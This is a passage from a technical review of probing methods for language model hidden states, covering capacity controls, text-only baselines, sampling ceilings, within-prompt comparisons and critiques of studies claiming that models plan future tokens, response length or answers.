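Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real parts of speech (93.7%). This is expected, since a random tag depends only on the word, while a part of speech also depends on the sentence. But the online code was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of the ten probe designs, while description length never did. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. On a larger part-of-speech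 dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, but the untrained network's code was about 50% longer.

For a probe that predicts tokens from GPT-J's vocabulary, with 100,000 examples, Voita and Titov's schedule would encode the first 100 tokens at log₂ 50,400 ≈ 15.6 bits each. No study of future tokens discussed so far reports such a code. Its length would help show whether the probe learns a general pattern or gradually memorizes individual cases, but would not reveal reliance on a surface cue, because a common word pair is also a strong regularity and gives a short code. The researcher also still has to choose the kind of probe, as Hewitt and colleagues point out.

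### Weights and examples

The simplest check on capacity is to vary the probe's size. When Hewitt and Liang reduced their linear probe to rank 10, accuracy fell by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 points on random tags, so most of the original capacity was unnecessary. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, but dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off inputs during training, did little to improve the nonlinear probes' selectivity. Dong and colleagues also varied the size of their probes of whole responses.

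If accuracy levels off at a small probe size, the information is probably in a simple form, but if it keeps rising, comparing probe sizes can't show why. When probes were trained on ELMo to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, one with a single hidden layer scored 92.3%, against 89.0% for the closest equivalent of a linear probe. ELMo might encode some grammar nonlinearly, or the larger probe might have learned to do part of the task.

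Published future-token and answer probes are large relative to their training data. The first two rows of the table below show Pal and colleagues' maps. The last two rows compare the adapter from *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* with a plain linear classifier, both at Qwen3-32B's hidden size of 5,120.

| Probe | Trained weights | Training examples | Weights per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J state to vocabulary | 4,096 × 50,400 ≈ 206 million | 100,000 positions | about 2,060 |
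| GPT-J state to future state | 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 17 million | 100,000 positions | about 170 |
| Rank-256 adapter | 2 × 5,120 × 256 ≈ 2.6 million | at most 48,000 problems | about 55 or more |
| Linear classifier, 20 answers | 5,120 × 20 = 102,400 | at most 48,000 problems | about 2 or more |

The last two rows count problems because every position in one chain of thought has the same final answer, so a chain of 7,000 tokens doesn't provide 7,000 independent examples. Xu, Yu and colleagues used up to 4,000 training problems for each of 12 tasks.

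For final answers, their adapter is less restricted than a linear probe, even though it passes the hidden state through only 256 units. A linear classifier over 20 answers multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with 20 rows, which has rank at most 20, so a 256-unit bottleneck doesn't limit what the classifier can compute. Hewitt and Liang note the same of their linear probes, whose rank was nominally 1,000 but could never exceed 45, the number of tags.

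The adapter then applies a nonlinear function, GeLU, to each of the 256 units. GeLU has the property that

GeLU(x) − GeLU(−x) = x

so a pair of units can pass on any weighted sum unchanged. Forty units are enough to copy any linear classifier over 20 answers, apart from its constants, and the remaining 216 can compute nonlinear features. The adapter can therefore do nearly everything the linear classifier can and much more, with about 26 times as many weights. When it reads an early answer, a control task would help to show how much of the work it did itself. For predicting tokens from the whole vocabulary, the bottleneck does restrict it, because a full linear map can have a rank of up to 5,120.

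### When a probe finds nothing

Capacity inflates a probe's score when what the probe memorised comes up again in the test set, as with repeated words or near-duplicate problems. If the probe memorises the quirks of individual training examples, its accuracy on new ones falls, so having more weights than examples doesn't automatically inflate the score. A positive result therefore needs controls for excess capacity and for overlap between the training and test sets. A probe that is too simple or has too little training data can miss information that is there, so a null result needs checks for both problems.

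Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues produced a clear case of such a false null. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's vectors and, for comparison, from fastText vectors, which depend only on the word. A BERT vector identifies its word in principle, so it can't contain less information than the fastText vector. Yet the probes did worse with BERT in six languages. In Finnish, the best of 50 probes left 0.25 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.19 with fastText, despite 162,584 training words and only 14 possible tags. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. Pal and colleagues had fewer examples and far more possible outputs (50,400 tokens).

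A positive control tests for this problem by giving the same probe a target that the hidden state certainly contains. Pal and colleagues' results include one, although they don't present it that way. GPT-J's output layer computes the next token from the last hidden state with a single matrix, after a normalisation step. A linear map to the vocabulary should therefore reach nearly 100% at distance one, but theirs reached 85.7%. The hidden state contained the information, so the 14-point shortfall comes from the probe's training. The map to a future state, which reuses GPT-J's trained output layer, reached 98.0%. Training may fail more often at longer distances, where the signal is weaker, so their low accuracies at distances three and four underestimate what a linear probe could achieve.

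The best positive controls use the same target as the null result. Xu, Yu and colleagues had models determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In their specially trained model, the adapter gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.51 with one digit left to count and 0.97 once the model had counted the last digit. The adapter could read the answer when it was present in the right form, so poor training doesn't explain the earlier failure. In some prompts, Merzouk and colleagues asked the model to count down to a given number, which fixes the length of the response. On Llama-3.1-8B, their probe's average error for these prompts was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for a constant guess, so the probe can read the response length when the prompt fixes it.

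A positive control only shows that a probe can find information in the form the control tests. The state after the last digit has to support writing "even" or "odd" soon, but an early plan might have a different form or be spread over several positions. For distant tokens in ordinary text, there may be no natural case where we can be sure the information is present. A researcher could then plant the information by assigning each vocabulary token a random direction and adding the direction for the eighth token ahead to every stored state. Retraining the probe on progressively weaker signals would show how strong a linear trace has to be for the probe to find it. If the probe misses even a strong signal, its failure on the original states is little evidence about the model.

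## Predicting a response from its prompt, and ruling out surface cues

Capacity controls show whether a probe learned the task by itself, but not whether cues in the prompt were enough to predict the answer. A small linear probe that detects a question's topic can pass any control task and still predict a lot about the response, because similar questions get similar answers. This problem is worst for probes that use the hidden state at the end of a prompt to predict a property of the whole response, since everything in that state comes from the prompt.

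### Six properties of a response

Dong and colleagues tried to predict six such properties, with two datasets for each.

| Property | Prompts | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | General instructions | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Maths problems | Number of steps |
| Character choice | First sentence of a story | One of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Common-sense questions | One of five options |
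| Answer confidence | Medical and science questions | Whether the chosen option is correct |
| Factual consistency | True and false statements | Whether the model judges the statement correctly |

The names of the last two properties are misleading. Both record whether the model was right according to reference labels, so the probes for them are probes for correctness.

The main experiments used four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. Each model generated a response to each prompt by greedy decoding, and Dong and colleagues trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units to predict the property. They chose the model layer and probe size that worked best for each target. They also balanced the classes, so guessing scores 25% for the animals, 20% for the options and 50% for correctness.

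If a model answers some questions in English and others in French, a probe can tell "yes" from "oui" just by detecting the language of the first word. To block this kind of shortcut, the researchers asked models to explain before answering and dropped stories that named the animal in the first two words.

The probes beat chance on all six properties. Accuracy stopped improving at about 8 hidden units for the correctness targets, 16 for length and reasoning steps, and 32 for animals and options, and no target needed more than 128. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the other for the same property, though less well. Within each model family, larger models were more predictable. The models did far worse than the probes when asked to estimate the length of their own responses or choose the animal in advance.

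### Does this show planning?

Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans its response if a probe's predictions are better than a trivial baseline, which in their case is random guessing. They don't report a text-only baseline, a predictor that sees the prompt's words but no hidden states. The words alone often give clues about the response. One of their prompts, "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?", calls for a long answer. A maths problem with many quantities takes many steps, a story that opens beside a pond may well feature a frog, and a model is more likely to get an obscure medical question wrong.

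Their other results don't rule this out. A probe that reads difficulty would transfer from one set of maths problems to another, because harder problems take more steps in both. A small probe could read difficulty, which might become readable only in later layers. Larger models have wider hidden states, which give the probe more inputs. The comparison with the models' own estimates is also uneven. The probe learned from many examples of the model's responses, while the model had only an instruction or a few examples. A text-only predictor with the same training as the probe might beat the model too.

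According to the appendix, Dong and colleagues got more data by cutting responses off several tokens before the revealing word and adding the hidden state at each cut to the dataset. They kept each cut response in the same split as its original, which prevents leakage between training and test data. But if the reported scores include these examples, they overstate what a probe can read from the prompt alone, because a half-written sentence about a creature in a tree narrows the choice of animal.

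When Dong and colleagues applied their probes at evenly spaced points in the response, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that models first outline the response, then focus on local wording, and finally return to the outline. The added examples may also explain this pattern. If the training examples came mostly from the end of the prompt and from just before the revealing word, the probes were trained on few examples from the middle of the response. Training a separate probe for each position would test this explanation.

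### How much of response length is in the text?

Merzouk and colleagues included many of the missing controls in their study of response length. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, using seven datasets. In two of these, the model has to count up or down to a given number. The other five contain maths problems, multiple-choice questions, trivia and tasks that need long reasoning. One probe predicts the total length of the response from the hidden states of all layers at the last token of the prompt.

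The table gives its average error for Llama on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The text-only baselines use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

| Predictor | Information used | Mean absolute error, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant median | None | 58.7 |
| Ridge regression | Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Ridge regression | Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
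| Ridge regression | Both | 50.5 |
| Linear probe | Hidden states at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |

The probe's error is 16.4 tokens lower than the constant guess's. Text baselines using simple features of the prompt achieve half of this improvement. Without these baselines, all of it would seem to come from something inside the model.

The other half may still come from the problem rather than a plan. Counting words misses much of what a reader would notice, such as how many calculations a problem requires. A weighted sum can combine many weak features, although Merzouk and colleagues argue that a single linear layer can't compute its target from them. This probe reads every layer, so it has about 135,000 inputs (33 × 4,096), and it was trained on at most 7,473 prompts.

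A stronger baseline would use another language model's hidden states. If a probe on Mistral's states predicted the length of Llama's responses as well as a probe on Llama's own states, both would probably be detecting how much work the problem requires. If the probe on Llama's states did much better, those states would contain something specific to how Llama responds, though this could be a general habit such as wordiness.

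Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their results. *LARFT* (2026), a study of training models to follow length instructions, describes a similar probe at the first generated token as reading the model's plan. But an instruction to write 200 words contains the number 200, so a probe can do well by detecting the requested length.

### Length estimates during the response

A second probe reads the hidden state at every position and predicts how many tokens remain. It needs a different baseline, because counting down from a good prediction at the start already gives a decent prediction at every later position. Merzouk and colleagues therefore took the first probe's estimate and subtracted one for each token written. On GSM8K, Llama's average error over all positions was 70.2 tokens for a constant guess, 44.0 for this countdown and 36.6 for the second probe. The probe's error was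 more than one token lower than the countdown's in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and more than one token higher in five.

Probing states in the middle of a response therefore often improves on the original estimate. The text alone might allow the same improvement, since a response that has reached "So the answer is" will probably end soon, but Merzouk and colleagues report no text-only baseline for partial responses.

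Probes trained on remaining token counts shuffled across responses had an error of 66.5 tokens, and probes trained on counts shuffled within each response had an error of 67.6, compared with 34.5 for the ordinary probe in the same run. Shuffling within a response keeps the information about its overall length but destroys the link to position, so most of the ordinary probe's advantage comes from tracking how far the response has got. Shuffling the labels doesn't control for surface cues, because progress through a response is visible in the text.

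Transfer to new datasets is a stricter test. On each one, the probe had to beat a baseline that always guessed that dataset's own median. Probes trained on natural-language datasets did so in 29 of 44 cases, but those trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28, both from counting up to counting down. A probe for counting can succeed by reading the number in the prompt, which doesn't help with a maths problem.

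Failed transfer is harder to interpret. On Llama, a probe trained on long reasoning tasks had an error of 108 tokens on GSM8K, while guessing the same length for every response had an error of 70. The probe may have ranked the responses correctly by length but overestimated all their lengths. Reporting correlations as well as errors would help show whether this happened.

Models sometimes write "Wait" before correcting themselves. Merzouk and colleagues found 55 cases in the responses of another model, Qwen3-4B. The probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at matched control positions. The probe may have learned to add about 70 tokens at this word because it usually comes before a long stretch of text, so the rise need not mean that the model has detected that more work remains. The controls matched the position in the response and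 the size of the probe's errors, but they were different words, so they don't rule this out. One could check whether larger jumps precede longer continuations among the 55 cases, or insert "Wait" into responses that were about to end.

Merzouk and colleagues also steered Llama by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states at layer 24. As they raised the strength from −8 to +8, the average response grew steadily from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. Length should change this way if the model uses the direction to control it. However, they chose this layer and range after trying three layers, and steering at the other two had erratic effects. At layer 8, a strength of +4 shortened the responses. At layer 16, the same strength made 67% of responses reach the 1,024-token limit, compared with 0.5% without steering. They didn't try random directions, so disturbing the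 states in some other way might have had a similar effect. They also didn't measure whether the steered answers were still correct.

All these results exclude responses that reached the token limit, because their full length is unknown. For Llama, this removed at most 0.5% of responses on GSM8K, but 14% to 16% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 31% to 37.5% on the long reasoning tasks. The results for MATH and the long reasoning tasks therefore leave out many of the longest responses, and can't show whether a probe would detect that a response is going to reach the limit.

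### The ceiling that sampling sets

Merzouk and colleagues sampled their responses, so even a perfect reading of the prompt would leave some error. Suppose a model answers A to a question in 70% of draws. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same in every draw, so it can't help a predictor tell the draws apart. The best strategy is always to guess A, which is right 70% of the time. For a prompt x and possible answers a,

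best possible accuracy on x = max_a p(a | x)

The ceiling for a dataset is the average of this quantity over its prompts. If half the prompts have a ceiling of 70% and half have 90%, no prompt-only predictor can have an expected score above 80%. A probe that scores 78% is then close to the ceiling, and one that scores 90% on a large test set probably had information from the responses.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling on accuracy from the prompt alone by drawing several responses to each prompt, but using the same draws to choose the best guess and to score it makes the estimate too high. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common answer in a set of ten draws will make up about 62% of them on average, although the true ceiling is 50%. Predicting each draw from the other nine avoids this bias, but slightly underestimates the ceiling because the most common answer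 among nine draws isn't always the model's most likely answer.

The best guess of a response's length from its prompt alone is the median length of responses to that prompt. Merzouk and colleagues drew ten responses to each GSM8K test problem. Predicting each response's length from the median of the other nine gave an average error of 34.8 tokens, and including the response itself in the median reduced this to 30.0. The lowest possible error for a prompt-only predictor is between these two figures, so the probe's error of 42.3 is between 7.5 and 12.3 tokens above it. The probe achieves 69% of the reduction in error from the constant guess to 34.8, and the text features achieve 34%.

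Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, which avoids this limit but can make a weak preference look like a decision. If a model gives a squirrel slightly more probability than a dog, its greedy story may always contain the squirrel, even though sampled stories would contain the dog almost as often. A probe that predicts the squirrel has learned which option is slightly more likely. Dong and colleagues suggest using averages over several samples, or training probes to predict the whole distribution.

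### Same prompt, different outcomes

The strongest control for surface cues in the prompt is to hold the prompt fixed, so that its topic, difficulty and wording are the same for every response. The researcher samples many responses, sorts them by outcome and tests whether a probe can distinguish the outcomes from hidden states during generation. A probe at the end of the prompt must have an AUC of exactly 0.5, because it receives the same state every time.

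After the first token, the states can differ, but only because the sampled words differ. A transformer's hidden states depend on its input tokens, so two responses with the same words so far also have the same states, apart from tiny numerical errors. The states can't encode a squirrel in one draw and a dog in the other while the text is identical. This control therefore still needs a text-only baseline that uses the words written so far. The sampling ceiling also applies after every token, with the partial response treated as part of the prompt.

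The control matters because most of the pairs behind a typical AUC compare responses to different prompts. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits these pairs into two groups:

AUC_pooled = λ AUC_within + (1 − λ) AUC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both responses answer the same prompt. If the dataset has only one response per prompt, λ is zero, and the pooled AUC does not directly test whether the probe can tell a good response from a bad one to the same prompt.

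Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a small example with two programming tasks. A coding agent, a language model that repeatedly edits and tests code, solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in only one of ten. Suppose a predictor ignores the attempts and gives every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9. There are 10 failures and 10 successes, so 100 pairs, and a tie counts as half:

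| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 90 / 100 = 0.90, but within each task the predictor does no better than chance. In this example, 18% of the pairs compare runs of the same task. The share is usually far smaller in real datasets with many tasks. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a study of how confidence relates to correctness, the share averaged less than 1%.

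### Probes for whether an answer will be correct

Many probes predict whether a model will succeed. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) gave maths problems to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and trained probes to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its chain of thought would lead to the right answer. They generated responses at temperature zero, which removes sampling noise, and balanced the data so half the answers were correct. As a text-only baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on the output of BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018.

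| Dataset | Llama: text only | Llama: probe | Mistral: text only | Mistral: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| School exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probes are more accurate than BERT in every comparison, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest gaps could be noise. The probe figures also appear to come from the best of 33 layers, which inflates them if the layer was chosen by test accuracy. Even if the gaps are real, BERT is poor at estimating mathematical difficulty, and a modern language model given the same problems would be a better text-only baseline.

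In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 444 programming tasks. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt reached an AUC of 0.881 in predicting whether the code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. Di Cicco then removed the linear effect of prompt length from every entry of the hidden state, and the probe still reached 0.842.

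This rules out prompt length as the main explanation, but difficulty remains a strong candidate. The benchmark divides its tasks into easy, medium and hard, and a probe that detected these levels could separate many successes from failures, but Di Cicco doesn't control for them. The data also include only the first attempt at each task, so they can't show whether the probe would distinguish two attempts at the same task.

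Bulut used a public dataset of 256 attempts at each of 128 maths problems by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which makes it possible to compare attempts at the same problem. Bulut reconstructed a probe by David (2025) that had predicted success from the first four tokens of a response with an AUC of 0.84. Bulut's version reached 0.849 when the test mixed attempts at different problems. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the same probe had an AUC of 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. In this comparison, it did no better than chance at any of the ten positions tested, from token 4 to token 512.

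A predictor with no access to the problem or the response did much better on the mixed test, reaching 0.981. It scored each attempt by how often the other 255 attempts at the same problem succeeded, so problem difficulty alone could explain the original result.

The hidden states held a little information about individual attempts. Bulut subtracted each problem's average from the states and trained a new probe on the result, which reached 0.556 at token 32. Most of the signal came from three problems with few failures, and in two of these, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. In those failures, the model had apparently skipped the reasoning and gone straight to an answer, and its first few words may already have shown this. Bulut took the hidden states from a compressed copy of the model, and the compression might have blurred weaker signals.

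Other studies find similar drops. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, a measure of the model's confidence ranked 80% of pairs correctly across questions but only 58% within a question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports a sharp drop for several models and benchmarks.

Even among responses to the same prompt, a probe can score above chance by using information already in the written text. In *ReasonOps* (2026), a classifier that used only features of the written reasoning reached a within-problem AUC of about 0.70. A hidden-state probe with the same score on finished reasoning would therefore add little to what the text features already predict.

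### Coding agents

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs by two models on 1,231 software tasks. They trained linear probes to predict properties of the agent's code, such as whether it passes the task's tests, at the current step or up to 50 steps later. The best AUC for current code was 0.84. Predictions stayed above chance up to roughly 25 steps ahead, a range Silva and colleagues call the agent's latent programming horizon.

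Their controls were better than most. No task had runs in both the training and test sets, probes trained on shuffled labels fell to 0.50, and the correctness probes reached an AUC of 0.63 to 0.78 on a second benchmark. But a probe could also do well on new tasks and benchmarks by recognising which tasks are hard, so these controls don't rule out task difficulty as the explanation.

A second problem is that the researchers tested the code only after each edit and kept the same label until the next one. A typical run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the code was often unchanged 25 steps later. A probe can then predict the future label by reading the current one. Scoring only the cases where the label changes would give a better estimate of how far ahead the states contain information about new code.

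Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed runs from the same collection, which includes ten attempts per task. They trained linear probes on hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns to predict whether the run would succeed. Among attempts at the same task, the average AUC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. The probes could identify which software project the agent was working on almost perfectly, so the states did contain information about the task.

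For one of the models, the data rule out a within-task AUC of about 0.55 or more, but not a smaller signal. The result also concerns predicting final outcomes early in a run, so it doesn't directly test Silva and colleagues' predictions about later edits. It does undermine claims that early hidden states reveal that an attempt will fail, such as the conclusion of *Doomed from the Start* (2026) that activations predict failure before the agent's behaviour becomes equally informative.

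Failure becomes more predictable as a run develops. In another collection, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from the agent's visible actions and messages. The within-task AUC rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after 20. By then the agent had done much of its work, and its mistakes could be visible in the log.

### Why predicted success is not a plan

Even a correctness probe that passed every control would show little about planning. A hidden state can encode that a problem is hard for the model without containing any part of a solution. The label "correct" also covers many different responses, so predicting it doesn't identify which one the model will produce.

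Halfway through Llama's reasoning on the Olympiad problems, Afzal and colleagues' probe predicted success with 76.5% accuracy. When they interrupted the model on 100 problems and asked for its answer immediately, only 28% of the answers matched its final answer. The prompt for an early answer was imperfect, since even after 99% of the reasoning only 57% matched. Still, the probe could often predict success when the model couldn't yet state the answer it would reach.

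A probe for the answer itself is more informative because it has to distinguish between particular outputs. But a text-only predictor that can solve the problem might predict the answer equally well whenever the model gets it right.

### A checklist for prompt probes

1. **Text-only baseline.** Train a strong text model on the same prompts and labels, and report how much the hidden states add. If the probe reads a partial response, give the baseline the same partial response. Check that the measuring points don't reveal the final length either. A state taken "halfway through" a response does, because nobody knows where halfway is until the response ends.

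2. **Label balance.** Balance the classes, and then check them within each topic or level of difficulty. A dataset with equal numbers of squirrels and frogs is still easy if every park story has a squirrel and every pond story has a frog.

3. **Shuffled options.** Present each multiple-choice question several times with the options in different orders. If the model keeps choosing the same answer under a new letter, the probe's prediction should move to that letter too. This exposes probes that have learned a link between certain questions and certain letters, though a probe that recognises the correct answer would pass.

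4. **Splits by template.** Keep all versions of a prompt together in either the training or the test set. Word problems that differ only in their names and numbers count as versions of the same prompt, as do repeated attempts at one task.

5. **Transfer.** Test the probe on a dataset with different topics and wording, and report both its error and its correlation with the true values. Success makes a dataset-specific cue less likely, but general cues such as difficulty will transfer.

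6. **Resampling.** Draw at least ten responses per prompt to estimate the ceiling. For probes that read states during the response, compare outcomes within each prompt and report this score separately from the pooled one. Prompts that always lead to the same outcome can't contribute to this comparison, so report how many remain.

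## When the final answer becomes readable during written reasoning

Researchers can train a probe to predict the final answer and apply it to every token of a chain of thought to see when its predictions become reliable. Xu and colleagues did this with a method they call Tele-Lens. They wanted to explain why, in earlier work, models still needed the reasoning to solve hard problems even though probes had seemed to detect answers before it began.

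### How Tele-Lens works

Tele-Lens reads one hidden state at a time. An adapter turns the state into a new vector of the same length, and the language model's own output layer turns that vector into token probabilities:

H̃ = GeLU((H + E_δ) A) B

P = softmax(H̃ L)

H is the hidden state at one token and one layer, a vector of d numbers. A is a d × 256 matrix that reduces H to 256 numbers, GeLU is a nonlinear function, and B is a 256 × d matrix that maps the result back to d numbers. E_δ is a vector that encodes how far ahead the adapter should predict, with a separate vector for each distance δ from 1 to 8 tokens. L is the output layer's matrix, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues kept L frozen and trained only A, B and E_δ.

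They trained a separate adapter for each layer and each of three targets. For the next eight tokens, they used the formula unchanged. For the final answer, they dropped E_δ and trained the adapter to predict the answer the model went on to give, right or wrong. For the total length of the reasoning, they replaced L with a layer that outputs a single number.

The final answer has to be a single token, so all 12 tasks have fixed answer sets, with 20 possible tokens in total. The table shows the three groups of tasks and Qwen3-32B's percentage accuracy when it answers directly and when it reasons first.

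| Group | Task | What the model has to do | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit steps | Parity | Say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| | Cycle | Say whether a path connects two points in a graph | 45.4 | 96.6 |
| | Subsum | Give the last digit of the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers | 8.4 | 94.7 |
| Implicit steps | GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 49.0 | 97.9 |
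| | MATH | Competition maths | 39.3 | 97.7 |
| | AIME | Harder competition maths | 33.3 | 76.7 |
| | MuSR | Deduction from a story | 55.8 | 65.5 |
| | Zebra | Logic puzzles | 50.6 | 90.2 |
| Knowledge | CSQA | Common-sense questions | 77.6 | 82.3 |
| | MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 78.8 | 91.4 |
| | QuALITY | Questions about a text | 92.6 | 97.3 |
| | GPQA | Expert-level science questions | 42.6 | 63.8 |

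Guessing scores 50% on Parity and Cycle and 10% on Subsum, so Qwen3-32B can't do any of the three explicit tasks without writing out its steps.

Xu and colleagues made the second model by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 48,000 problems from the same tasks, rewarding correct answers in the right format. Its reasoning averages about 1,300 characters, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B. Xu and colleagues treat this model as an upper bound on planning, because a model trained on the tasks should have the best chance of predicting where its reasoning will lead.

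### Late answers and early hints

On the explicit tasks, the probe could read the answer only at the end. For Parity, Xu and colleagues probed the model's states just after it counted each of the last few digits. For the 7B model, the probe gave the answer average probabilities of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 with three, two and one digits left, and 0.97 after the last digit. For Qwen3-32B, the averages were 0.52 and 0.51 with two digits and one digit left, and 0.94 after the last. In Cycle, the model follows connections from one point to the next. The probe stayed near chance until the model either reached its target or completed a loop without finding it.

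On the knowledge tasks, CSQA and MMLU, by contrast, accuracy rose within the first few tokens of reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, the probe became highly confident within five tokens on 16.2% of CSQA questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions, but on no Parity problems.

On almost every task, however, even the best early probe was less accurate than the model's direct answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression from pattern matching and doesn't come from a planned chain of reasoning. But the comparison shows only that the probe can read less from an early state than the model can produce on demand, not how the model arrived at what the probe reads. When the model answers directly, it uses all its layers at a position where it has to produce an answer. At the start of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B is about to write something like "Okay, let's see", and doesn't need to have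 the answer ready in that state.

When probes predicted the next eight tokens, top-5 accuracy for the 7B model exceeded 50% only at distances one and two. Distance one is the ordinary next token, so this is only one token of extra look-ahead. Accuracy stayed higher at longer distances in Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning repeats a fixed pattern. In Cycle, for example, lines such as "3. v_361 -> v_963" always have the full stop and the arrow in the same places, so a probe can predict those tokens from the format alone. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B, especially on the tasks with fixed patterns.

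The adapter's design may lower these scores. Since

(H + E_δ) A = HA + E_δ A

changing the distance only adds a different constant to each of the 256 units. The adapter has to predict eight different tokens from the same 256 weighted sums of the hidden state. A separate adapter for each distance might do better, particularly at longer distances.

Predictions of reasoning length were unreliable on most tasks but good on Parity and Subsum. Xu and colleagues don't count these two results as planning, because both models work through the input item by item on these tasks. A longer input therefore leads to longer reasoning, and the probe only has to detect the input's length. They argue that Cycle lacks this shortcut because the length of its reasoning depends on the path between the two points, not on the number of connections in the prompt.

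But the generated problems still leave part of the shortcut in place. In half of them, n connections form one loop, and the path between two random points averages n/2 steps. In the other half, the connections form two equal loops, and a model that starts in one returns to its starting point after exactly n/2 steps. With n spread evenly between 4 and 100, n alone would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the number of steps. A probe that does badly on Cycle has therefore missed a useful cue in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about planning.

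### Parity on six digits

Suppose the model has to say whether the digit 8 occurs an even or odd number of times in 838858. It goes through the string and keeps a count.

| Digit | Count so far | Parity so far | Digits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | odd | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | odd | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | even | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | odd | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | odd | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | even | 0 |

Both models write the running count in their text at every step. In an example from Qwen3-32B, the last line of the count is "Fourteenth is 7 → count = 9".

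Imagine a probe that reads this count perfectly and knows nothing about the remaining digits. Its best guess is usually that the parity won't change. If m digits are left and each is the target digit with probability q, this guess is right with probability

(1 + (1 − 2q)^m) / 2

If all ten digits were equally common, q would be 0.1, and the probe would be right 90% of the time with one digit left and 82% with two. Tele-Lens gave the answer an average probability of 0.51, so it would seem to have failed to detect even the running count.

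But in the two strings that Xu and colleagues print, the target makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14, or 49% overall. If these are typical, the guess is right only 51% of the time with one digit left, and 50% of the time before that. After the last digit, it is always right. A probe that only read the running count would therefore produce almost the same results as Tele-Lens.

The parity so far becomes the final parity when the digits run out, so the final jump need not involve any new information about the future. In Xu and colleagues' plotted example from the 7B model, the jump comes after the model has written the total and just before a sentence beginning "Since the count is". By then the probe is decoding a result that the model has just computed and written down, so a reader of the text would know the answer too.

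To check whether the probe reads the count at earlier steps, one could compare the answer it favours with the parity so far. After the fifth digit of 838858, a probe that reads the count should lean towards "odd", but it would lean towards "even" if the model had already included the sixth digit in its count. The average probability given to the final answer can't distinguish a probe that leans towards the current parity from one that picks up no information.

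The probabilities near 0.5 are more informative just before the last digit than at the start. With one digit left, the count so far is in the text and the last digit is in the prompt, so the model could get the answer by looking up that digit and changing the parity if necessary. The probe finds no sign that it does. At the start, there is no answer for a probe to find, because Qwen3-32B's direct answers show that it can't work out the parity without written reasoning. It might still have a plan to count the digits one by one and then state the parity, but a probe for the final answer can't detect a plan to compute an answer the model doesn't have yet.

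### Could the probe have missed an early answer?

To save storage, Xu and colleagues kept 5% of the reasoning tokens from Qwen3-32B for training, and 10% from the 7B model. With up to 4,000 training problems per task and evenly sampled tokens, the Qwen3-32B adapter would have been trained on about 200 Parity states from any one position, and the 7B adapter on about 400. All 30 AIME problems went into the test set, which left 11 tasks for training. The first five positions therefore supplied at most 11,000 (5 × 200 × 11) of Qwen3-32B's 2.4 million training states, or less than 0.5%. A training batch of 8,000 states would contain about 37 of these early states, about three of them from Parity.

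This matters only if early states represent the answer differently from later ones. The adapter can learn a shared representation from the many later states and recognise it at the start. But it had few examples of any representation specific to early states, and training did little to make it learn one because early states barely affected its average error.

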